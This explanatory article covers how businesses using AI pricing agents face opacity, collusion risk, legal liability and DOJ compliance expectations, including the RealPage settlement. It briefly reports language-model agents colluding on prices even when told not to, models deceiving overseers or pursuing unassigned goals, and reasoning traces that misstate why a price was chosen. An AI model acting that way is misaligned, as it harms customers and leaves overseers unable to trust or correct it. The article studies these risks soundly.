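# What businesses must know, test and monitor when AI agents make economic decisions for them

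## Handing economic decisions to an agent nobody can fully inspect

Businesses in air travel, hotels, retail and other trades have let software set prices for decades. A conventional pricing algorithm uses data on sales, stock and competitors' prices to forecast how customers will respond, then sets or recommends a price. Some businesses have recently begun to hand pricing, bidding, trading, lending and purchasing to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as changing a price, rather than only giving advice. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word.

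Usually one business, the developer (for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), builds the model underlying an agent, and another, the deployer, uses the agent on its own behalf. It is hard to say how many deployers there are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" can mean many things, and few of those companies may have let an agent change prices unsupervised. In March 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), still thought that actual adoption might be modest, though it noted a surge of interest and investment (*AI and collusion*, 2026).

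Neither the deployer nor the developer can fully explain why an agent acts as it does, so it is unclear what a deployer ought to know about its own agent. Three sets of expectations are relevant. Antitrust enforcers expect a company to have a compliance programme, with policies, training, checks and reporting lines that prevent and detect breaches of law, and they now ask whether it covers pricing software. Bank supervisors expect banks to limit losses from wrong or misused models, a practice called model risk management, partly by having the models checked by people able to challenge their builders. Governments, including Singapore's, have begun to publish guidance specifically for AI agents on how to limit them, test them and keep people answerable for them.

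### How an agent sets a price

An online retailer with 5,000 products might use an agent that changes each price four times a day, which amounts to 20,000 pricing decisions daily. The retailer, as the deployer, rents the model from a developer.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025) describes experiments in which pricing agents set each price through a single query to a language model. The query began with an instruction to help a user with pricing and to treat long-run profit as the top priority. It then gave the product's cost and a record of the last 100 rounds, with every firm's prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. It also included the model's notes from the previous round, on pricing strategies to try next and lessons so far, which allowed a strategy to last from one round to the next. The model replied with new notes and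 a price, in a format that an ordinary program could read. The program applied the price, calculated sales and profits, added them to the record and sent the next query.

A commercial agent follows much the same pattern with more tools. It might look up stock levels, read rivals' web pages, and take several steps before it sets a price. The text the model writes along the way is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Older self-learning pricing software left no comparable record, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) points out that a language-model agent's reasoning can, in principle, be inspected. However, the trace may not give the real reasons for a price.

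### Why the retailer may not know what its agent is doing

A system is opaque when people can observe its behaviour but cannot reliably determine the reasons for it, either from the system's internals or from its own explanation. The retailer's agent is opaque, but that is only one of three reasons the retailer may lack information about it.

Nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to explain a particular decision. A large model holds hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains that these values can be printed out, but that it is very hard to work backwards from them to the computation they carry out. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) traces part of the difficulty to a deep network's useful ability to select which variables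 to use, a choice an analyst made in older statistical work. Because the network makes that selection, it is hard to tell afterwards which inputs mattered and how much. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, but neither a retailer nor the model's developer can rely on it to explain why a kettle's price rose by four dollars this morning.

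The developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests showed, and what standing instructions it adds to every query, but it may not pass this information on. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that these added instructions, known as system prompts, are generally hidden, so the retailer's own instructions may be only part of what the model receives. Developers may also withhold the reasoning trace or show it selectively. Customers may not even see which model is used. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses agents that choose the model for a task without the customer observing the choice, and argues that charging by the amount of computation gives the seller a reason to choose badly.

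To find out how much developers disclose, Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents from public material and correspondence with the companies. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four sent substantive comments. These findings are evidence about what developers publish. A large customer may well get more information under contract, and a retailer that has never asked for it cannot assume that the developer would have refused.

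An agent can make more decisions than people can practically review, even if the developer disclosed everything and every trace were complete, accurate and in plain English. At one minute per decision, reading 20,000 decisions would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 42 people. Hiring that many reviewers would defeat the purpose of having an agent. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor, and doubts that human oversight alone can be enough.

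"The AI is a black box" can describe any of these situations, but they call for different responses. The retailer can do nothing about unreadable internals, which are a scientific problem, but it can question the developer, negotiate the contract, or choose another supplier. It can manage the volume of decisions by sampling them, automating checks, or letting the agent make fewer.

### Competitive prices, high prices and collusion

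Researchers and competition authorities have focused most on the risk that pricing agents will settle on prices that are too high. Judging whether a price is too high requires some idea of what the right price would have been, which an example with two shops can illustrate.

Two shops sell similar kettles, which cost them $20 each. A shop's weekly sales are 80 kettles, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If the rival charges $40, a shop earns most by also charging $40, so when both charge $40, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. This $40 is the competitive benchmark, which economists call the static Nash price. It is the price that maximizes each firm's profit in a single round, given the other's price. If one owner held both shops, the most profitable price would be $50, the monopoly price. Any price above the $40 benchmark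 is called supracompetitive.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $800 | $800 |
| $50 | $50 | $900 | $900 |
| $42.50 | $50 | $1,012.50 | $675 |

Both shops do better at $50 than at $40, but if one cuts its price to $42.50 while the other stays at $50, it gains $112.50 that week. The high price would therefore not last if the shops competed only once. But they compete every week. If a cut sends both prices back to $40, the shop that cut first earns $100 less in each following week than if it had stayed at $50. By the end of the third week its total loss exceeds its initial gain, so a patient shop keeps its price at $50.

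The shops can get there through explicit or tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, they make an agreement. In a 2016 case cited by the CMA, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the deal. *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (OECD, 2025) describes a similar American case, in which the sellers wrote code to make their software follow the agreement. The software was only a tool in these cases, and this kind of conduct is plainly illegal. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive benchmark without any agreement or communication, because each expects that a price cut would not increase its profits. The law is much less settled when software reaches that point by itself. In simulations reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two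 patient language-model agents priced about 22% above the benchmark, or about $49 for the kettles.

A high price can also come from a mistake. Suppose a shop's software estimates demand from past sales and ignores the rival. If the two shops' prices happen to have moved together, the data will show sales falling by one kettle for each dollar the shop adds to its price, when raising only its own price would actually lose two. The software will then calculate that $50 is the best price, even though retaliation plays no part in the calculation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing software with a wrong model of demand can systematically set prices above the benchmark. High prices may also come from a firm's market power. In simulated electricity markets, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found high markups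 in one case with no sign of punishment for undercutting, and attributed them to market structure. Price levels alone could not distinguish that case from the ones that looked like tacit collusion.

So a retailer that finds its kettle priced at $50 knows only that the price needs explaining. It may not know even that, because it has no formula for real demand and must estimate the $40 too.

### What changes when the delegate is software

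Economists had a theory of delegating to "agents" long before AI agents existed. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) describes an agent whose action affects the welfare of a principal. The principal faces one of two difficulties. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent did or infer it from the result, because luck also affects the result. For example, a patient cannot tell from a slow recovery whether the doctor was careless. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but not what the agent knew when choosing it, and so cannot judge whether it was the right choice.

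The retailer's problem is mostly hidden information. It has a record of every price but doesn't know the agent's basis for it, including which web pages the agent read, how it interpreted them, and whether it expected a rival to follow. Some of the agent's actions before it set the price are hidden too.

The classic remedy is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger yield from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner does not work hard. A $100 bonus for the larger yield is enough to make him work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Imperfect monitoring also helps. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, notes that watching everything an agent does is usually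 impossible or too expensive. He shows that, in his model, any further information about the agent's action can be used to make both sides better off.

Much of this does not carry over to software. A language model has no use for a bonus and no career or professional reputation to protect. Arrow thought that ethics and reputation largely kept doctors diligent, since their fees do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents usually fail through lack of competence, not bad motives. In early tests in 2023, one of the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues ran on GPT-4 issued a command to set the price to the letter C, an error that no pay scheme would have prevented.

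Researchers disagree about whether conflicting interests are part of the problem with AI agents. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which models deceived their overseers or pursued goals that nobody had given them, and conclude that the full theory, including conflicting interests, applies to AI agents. Kolt, writing a year earlier, called the evidence for self-interest limited but growing. The dispute matters less for the retailer, because even a perfectly obedient agent would still be a problem. The instruction "Maximise long-run profit" leaves out almost everything else the retailer wants, such as keeping customers' trust and staying within competition law. Hadfield and Koh compare this to an incomplete contract, which cannot specify what to do in every situation. Human employees fill many of the gaps using common sense and shared norms. An agent may fill them differently, and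 if the same agent handles all 5,000 products, it can repeat one mistake on every one.

The retailer can limit what the agent may do, but tighter limits mean more review work for its staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats each permission as a setting that can be adjusted by degree. If the retailer lets the agent move prices by up to 20% without approval, its staff review less, but more can go wrong before anyone notices. If it requires approval for every change, it needs the 42 readers again.

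Another difference, perhaps the most awkward one for pricing, is who bears the loss when the agent goes wrong. In the standard theory the principal does, and so has a reason to investigate. But an agent that holds the kettle at $50 earns the retailer $900 a week, when competition would have left it $800. The customers bear the loss, and the retailer's own sales report shows the agent doing its job well.

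## Whether not knowing what the agent did protects the business

If those customers sue, or a competition authority investigates, the retailer may answer that it did not know what its agent was doing. Whether that helps depends on the claim. For some claims, what the business knew is irrelevant. For others, the claimant must show constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable business in the retailer's place would have known. Some claims require actual knowledge, though courts may treat wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as the same thing. A few claims require intent.

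| Claim over an agent's acts | State of mind the claimant must show |
|---|---|
| Contract: enforcing a deal the agent made | None |
| Contract: undoing a deal the other side made by mistake (Singapore) | Actual knowledge of the mistake, or constructive knowledge plus sharp practice |
| Consumer protection: misleading statements | Often none |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable harm |
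| Antitrust: joining a scheme on a shared platform (EU) | Awareness of the scheme |
| Antitrust: collusion through an independent provider (EU) | Knowledge and intent to contribute, or foreseeable collusion and acceptance of the risk |

### Contracts the agent makes

A deal that software makes will usually bind the business using it, even if nobody there knew about the deal. In a 2007 English case, software quoted insurance premiums and issued policies on criteria the insurers had agreed. The High Court concluded that a policy bound the insurer even while the insurer was unaware of it.

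The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on that case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed little human attention. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, leaving fewer orders on the exchange. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 had offered that price, about ten bitcoin for one ether, or 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

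B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the ten-bitcoin price as a fallback for when there were too few orders to work from. Quoine argued that the contracts should be undone because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They decided that he had not. He had thought such trades unlikely and chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". B2C2 won on the contract claim.

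The majority also took into account what the programmer, or whoever is running the program, learns after it is written but before a contract forms. Someone who discovers that other traders are making a mistake, and leaves the program running to profit from it, cannot rely on having been innocent when the program was written.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the majority's approach required either prophetic foresight of these particular trades or a belief that every trade at that price must be a mistake. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades happened. Boonen's email the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", gave a good idea of what it would have thought. On this view, a business cannot keep a windfall merely because nobody was monitoring its software when it made the trades.

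The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a language model. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work back from a trade to a choice Boonen had made. A language model can produce a different output each time from the same input, and nobody chose its response to a particular situation. The developer trained it, and the retailer may have written only a few lines of instructions.

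Suppose the retailer's agent also buys stock, and a supplier lists kettles at $2 instead of $20. The agent orders 5,000 and writes in its reasoning trace that the price is probably an error. No employee reads the trace. It is unclear whether the retailer "knows" of the mistake. Mance's approach would probably release the supplier from the contract. The majority's approach might not, unless a court treated the trace as the retailer's own knowledge. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

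### Blaming the agent

A bolder defence is that the agent acted by itself and the business did nothing wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that this defence could succeed. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Under American copyright law, the user's general instruction may be too remote from the copying to make the user directly liable. The instruction is also poor evidence that the user knew about the copying or was wilfully blind to it, and the user may have had no practical ability to supervise the agents. A company whose employee did the same copying at work would find it harder to escape liability, because American law generally makes companies liable for what employees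 do within the scope of their work.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the goals the agent pursued to judge those people's intent, its predictions to judge what they could foresee, and its safety measures to judge whether they took enough care.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Jake Moffatt had used Air Canada's chatbot after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but another page of the airline's website said that the discount was not available after travel. The tribunal member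 called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt did not have to show that Air Canada knew the answer was wrong. The company was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It offered no information about the nature of the chatbot and could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is simpler than an agent that sets prices, but the reasoning would easily apply to an agent that tells a customer something false. Many consumer-protection laws go further and prohibit misleading statements even if the business was careful.

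California has now barred part of this defence by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

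The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and the text supports that reading. A defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault belongs to others. The retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent raised the price on its own, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen this. For an opaque agent, the two arguments are nearly the same. The foreseeability argument gets weaker as researchers publish more experiments in which agents raise prices on their own. The retailer might also blame the developer, and a court would then want to know what each of them had tested.

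AB 316 does not create a new duty either. A claimant must still show that the defendant broke an existing rule, such as California's general duty to use ordinary care. No reported decision appears to have applied AB 316 yet.

### When an antitrust violation belongs to the company

EU law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which firms have direct or indirect contact and then act on it in the market. A case about Lithuanian travel agencies shows that a company's liability can depend heavily on what it knew. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the EU Court of Justice's judgment of January 2016.

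The agencies sold holidays through an online booking system, E-TURAS. In August 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through its internal mailbox saying that discounts would be limited to 3% from two o'clock that afternoon, and then changed the software to apply the limit. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only with extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful practice because they used the system and had not objected. Some said they had never read the message.

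The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency ought to have known its content. A national court could presume that the agency knew if other consistent evidence supported this, but the agency had to have a realistic chance to show otherwise, for example by proving that it had not looked at that part of the system. If an agency did know of the message, a court could presume that it had joined the scheme unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter, or offered other evidence that it had not joined, such as proof that it regularly gave discounts above 3%. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough, since an agency had no way of knowing who else had received the message. If an agency did not know of the message, a court could not infer from the technical limit alone that it had joined.

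In *Eturas*, somebody else ran the software. The retailer has its own pricing agent, so the law may treat the agent more like an employee. Under EU competition law, a company is liable for the actions of a person authorised to act for it, even if its senior managers know nothing about them, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The law treats independent providers differently, and the leading case is *VM Remonts*, which the Court decided later in 2016.

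Bristows (2016), in *European Court rules on competition liability for outside contracts*, describes the facts. Three food suppliers bid for a Latvian municipal contract using the same legal adviser. One of the adviser's employees set the bids by reference to each other so that a chosen supplier would be the most competitive. The Court held that a supplier was liable for the adviser's conduct only in one of these situations:

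- the adviser was really acting under the supplier's direction or control;
- the supplier knew what its competitors and the adviser were trying to achieve, and intended to contribute;
- the supplier could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The Advocate General, who advised the Court on the case, had suggested presuming that companies are responsible for their contractors unless they show otherwise. The Court did not adopt this presumption.

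An agent that changes the retailer's prices on the retailer's instructions looks much more like an employee than like an independent law firm. If courts treat it like an employee, ignorance will not protect the retailer when its agent agrees with a rival's agent to keep kettles at $50. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article on EU law, accepts that a predictable algorithm's conduct is attributable to the firm but finds attribution difficult when the algorithm is autonomous. The British regulator, the CMA, takes a firmer line. Its message, as summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on algorithmic pricing starts to bite in Europe*, is that businesses are fully accountable for what they do through algorithms and cannot avoid liability by delegating. The regulator's position seems more likely to prevail, because if unpredictability were a defence, companies would have a reason to buy unpredictable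 software.

The agent's developer may well be an independent provider. Suppose a retailer and its rival rent agents from the same supplier, which has adjusted them so that neither undercuts the other. The retailer does not control the supplier and may know nothing about the adjustment. But if the supplier's sales brochure promised "an end to price wars", the retailer would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the result.

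The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover pricing algorithms in the chapter on exchanging information. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), the guidelines treat "collusion by code" as clearly problematic and suggest that other uses of pricing tools may also carry material risks. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission adopted them before many businesses had begun letting language-model agents set prices.

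### High prices without an agreement

These cases all involve contact between competitors, directly or through somebody else. If two agents only watch each other's public prices and settle at $50, there may be no contact, and both retailers may have complied with the law. The harm is still the same. Each shop sells 30 kettles a week instead of the 40 it would sell at $40, and the customers who still buy pay $600 a week more in total across the two shops.

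Tacit collusion is largely lawful in the world's major economies. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the US Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful". Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, explain that a main reason for this tolerance is the belief that people can hardly manage tacit collusion, since firms that never communicate have trouble settling on one of many possible high prices. The paper's example of tacit collusion is a petrol station that silently copies the prices of the station across the road.

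Prohibiting tacit collusion is also difficult in practice, because any sensible shopkeeper looks at the competition before setting a price. To stop the retailer from colluding tacitly, a court would have to either order it to ignore its rival, which no business can do, or set the price of kettles itself.

Enforcers have some other options. Riemer and colleagues point to the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Amazon's pricing algorithms, which looked at whether they induced competitors to raise prices. Legislators have also made it easier to bring a claim without direct evidence of a conspiracy, as California did with AB 325. But if a claim depends on an agreement, the claimant must still prove there was one.

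The retailer does not have to want high prices either. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two language-model agents choose how much of two products to make. One set of instructions told the agents to dominate and undercut their competitor, and another used neutral phrases about efficient production. With the neutral instructions, each agent had taken over one product after two rounds, while with the aggressive ones the agents took five rounds to reach a partial split. The experiment was small, with ten rounds for each set of instructions, and two firms can specialise for competitive reasons. But it shows that a manager could write an instruction that looks harmless to a lawyer and still get a divided market.

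Several proposals would close this gap by regulating the software or its results, without anyone having to find an agreement. According to Riemer and colleagues, a pioneering 2018 analysis by the economist Joseph Harrington considered enforcing competition law against such agents either by examining how the algorithm works or by simulating how it behaves. They think examining the algorithm will not work for agents that reason in text, because the text is not reliable evidence of why the agent chose a price.

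They therefore propose presuming that such agents collude unless the business shows, through the agent's behaviour in realistic simulations, that the agent does not undermine competition. Only certified agents could make market decisions. In their own experiments, agents colluded even when told not to, so a business could not rebut the presumption just by showing that it had honestly told its agent not to collude.

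Under a different rule, only the prices a business charged would matter. If the retailer keeps charging $50 when undercutting its rival would earn it $112.50 more that week, the missed profit, called regret, would need explaining. Nobody would have to work out what the retailer knew or wanted.

Critics object that these rules would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. A human manager may watch a rival's prices and keep the kettle at $50 because she expects the rival to match any cut. It seems odd to prohibit an agent from doing the same when the customer pays the same price either way. A strict rule might also discourage businesses from using agents that would cut costs or react faster to a rival's discount.

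Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerated tacit collusion because it was rare, unstable and hard to prove, not because it was harmless, and that this reason disappears if agents make collusion easy. This is a good answer if agents do make it easy, but the evidence so far comes mostly from simulated markets with a few sellers. Riemer and colleagues argue that real markets may be even more favourable to collusion, because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. But real markets also have changing costs, new entrants and customers who behave unexpectedly, which make it harder to keep prices high. This evidence seems to justify requiring a business to test its agent before use. A presumption that every untested agent colludes is harder to justify, especially for a small shop with dozens of competitors.

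### Whether it pays not to look

If liability depends on what a business knows, it may prefer not to find out. Suppose the retailer has its staff read a sample of the agent's reasoning traces and, according to one, the agent will hold the kettle at $50 because the rival has been following its prices. The retailer now has a document that a claimant could use against it. A competitor that never reads its agent's traces has a better chance of being able to say truthfully that it knew nothing.

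The cases give some support to the worry that a business is safer not knowing what its agent did. In *Eturas*, an agency could defend itself by proving that it had not looked at the message. In *Quoine*, anything B2C2 had learned about the buyers' mistake before the trades would have counted against it. Testing carries a similar risk, because a retailer that has seen its agent collude in a simulation would struggle to argue later that the same behaviour was unforeseeable.

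But ignorance protects a business less than this suggests. It is no defence to a claim that doesn't depend on knowledge, such as a supplier's claim for payment for goods the agent ordered. In negligence, failing to check may itself be what the business did wrong. Deliberate ignorance is worse, because a court may treat it as knowledge. A retailer that switched off its agent's logs after hearing complaints about its prices would run that risk. Missing records can also hurt the party that should have had them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, although it was best placed to do so. The tribunal assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure.

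Checking what the agent did is also safer than a business might fear, as long as it acts on what it finds. In *Eturas*, even an agency that had read the message could avoid liability by objecting or by giving larger discounts. A retailer that finds evidence of tacit collusion does not break the law by learning about it, since tacit collusion is largely lawful. The main danger is finding evidence of something unlawful, such as messages between the two agents, and doing nothing about it.

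Businesses still have some incentive not to look, partly because of how penalties work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent has a 10% chance of breaking the law in a given year, that one violation in ten is discovered, and that the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is $10,000. Now suppose that monitoring halves the chance of a violation but produces records that lead to half of all violations being discovered. The expected fine rises to $25,000, and the retailer must also pay the reviewers, so it is worse off even though its agent is safer.

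The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, whom Mukherjee and Chang cite, argues that a company's liability should therefore depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. If the fine in the example fell to $200,000 for a company that had monitored properly and reported what it found, the expected fine would be $5,000, half what it would be if the company did not look. Competition authorities already reward reporting this way. The travel agency that told the Lithuanian authority about the discount limit received immunity from fines.

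## What antitrust enforcers expect a company to know about its pricing software

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division prosecutes price fixing as a crime, but it gives companies some credit for having tried to prevent it. Until 2019 it gave no credit for even a good compliance programme, according to Latham & Watkins' *Antitrust Division Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), although a cartel member could escape prosecution by being the first to report the cartel.

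The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (November 2024) lists questions that help prosecutors judge a company's antitrust compliance programme, including questions about AI and pricing software. It has no legal force, and its factors are not meant as a checklist or formula, but it shows companies what prosecutors are likely to ask.

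### What a compliance programme can earn

Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the company and when they recommend a sentence. At the charging stage, they look at how well the programme worked at the time of the offence and how the company has improved it since. Detecting a violation early also gives the company its best chance of leniency, which protects it from prosecution if it cooperates against the other participants.

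At sentencing, an effective compliance programme takes three points off the company's culpability score, which affects its fine. It can also help the company avoid probation. The company doesn't get the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence. Prosecutors also presume that the programme was ineffective if certain senior staff, including anyone with authority to set prices, took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. To rebut the presumption, the company must show, among other things, that its programme found the violation before outsiders did or were likely to. The company could therefore lose the reduction if a pricing manager avoids finding out what the agent is doing.

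The U.S. Department of Justice says companies that want to avoid court-ordered reporting or an outside monitor in civil cases should expect its civil lawyers to consider many of the same factors as in criminal cases. The civil guidance may matter more to a retailer with a pricing agent, since the government's best-known case about pricing software, against RealPage, was civil.

A company cannot know in advance how much credit it will get, because prosecutors decide case by case. This weakens the incentive to monitor, because a retailer can easily estimate what reviewers will cost but can only guess what they might save it in a future investigation.

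### The Department's questions about AI

The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include "an intelligent software agent". It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". But it also includes questions about "algorithmic revenue management software", so a company with simpler pricing tools should expect questions too.

Prosecutors ask how the company's risk assessment covers the technology it uses, and whether it assesses the antitrust risk of new tools as it deploys them. An assessment that the kettle retailer wrote before it had an agent would be a poor answer. The guidance doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment, but it has prosecutors ask, "Are compliance personnel involved in the deployment of AI and other technologies". The retailer would have to answer no if its pricing team set up the agent alone and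 told the compliance officer a month later.

The next, harder question asks whether the compliance staff have "an understanding of the AI and other technology tools used by the company". The guidance doesn't define "understanding", and none of its questions mentions data inputs. A reasonable reading is that the compliance officer should know what instructions the agent has, what information it receives, and which prices it can change without approval. A retailer can find all of this out. Requiring the officer to know why the model chose a particular price would be less reasonable, because no company could comply.

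Prosecutors ask whether a company's compliance programme can "monitor and detect decision-making by AI or other technology tools" to ensure that the tools aren't breaking antitrust law. They also ask whether the company checks price changes for signs of price fixing, whether it uses statistical tests, and whether compliance staff can quickly get all the data they need. Finally, they ask whether its spending on technology for compliance is comparable to its spending on technology for other functions. A retailer whose agent makes 20,000 pricing decisions a day, while its compliance officer gets a monthly spreadsheet, would find it hard to give a good answer to that last question.

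Another question in the guidance is how quickly the company can "detect and correct decisions made by AI" that are "not consistent with the company's values". If the retailer reviews prices every Monday, its agent can make 140,000 decisions between reviews, including 28 on a single kettle. Being able to switch the agent off within a minute helps little if nobody checks the prices until Monday. This question is broader than the others, because a company's values can rule out prices that the law allows.

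Staff training should also cover permitted and prohibited uses of AI. The manager who writes the agent's instructions needs this training at least as much as the sales staff who meet competitors at trade shows, because two agents with neutral-sounding instructions divided a market between them in the small experiment described earlier.

The guidance dates from the last months of the Biden administration. The Trump administration has continued the RealPage litigation, and the resulting court judgments describe in much more detail what a company should know about its pricing software.

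### Knowing the inputs: the RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The data allegedly included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and much of it came straight from the software that landlords used to collect rent and manage leases.

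The government also alleged that the software had rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords knew the software was meant to align their prices. According to the complaint, landlords and RealPage used a version of the saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, ProPublica reported. The figure covers only that landlord, and rents can rise for many reasons. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

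The two sides settled in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which sets out the terms, distinguishes the data used to train a model from the data the software uses when it recommends a particular rent, a stage the judgment calls runtime operation.

| Part of the software | Main limit in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
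| Other owners' confidential data used in training | At least 12 months old and not from a lease still in effect |
| Local detail learned from that data | No finer than a state for three existing models; nationwide for others |
| Automatic acceptance of recommended rents | Only within limits that each user sets |
| Caps on daily changes in recommended rents | The same percentage for rises and falls, chosen by the user |
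| Outside monitoring | A monitor for three years, with up to 18 months more, who can inspect the code and training documents |

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data to use in its pricing software and must not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's case against it continued (WSOC-TV). RealPage has since argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners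 and operators. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in those cases (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

For a landlord, knowing the inputs to its pricing software means knowing whose data the software uses to recommend a rent, whose data trained it, and where the landlord's own data goes. A landlord can find out all three without understanding the model's calculations.

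The U.S. Department of Justice chose the 12-month limit partly because 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases are longer. It says that suitable limits depend on the industry, so the 12-month limit is not a safe harbour for companies in other industries. Kettle prices that change four times a day go out of date much faster than rents. But a model could also learn from old data how a rival usually responds to a price cut, and the rival may still respond that way a year later.

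### What a company that uses the software must find out

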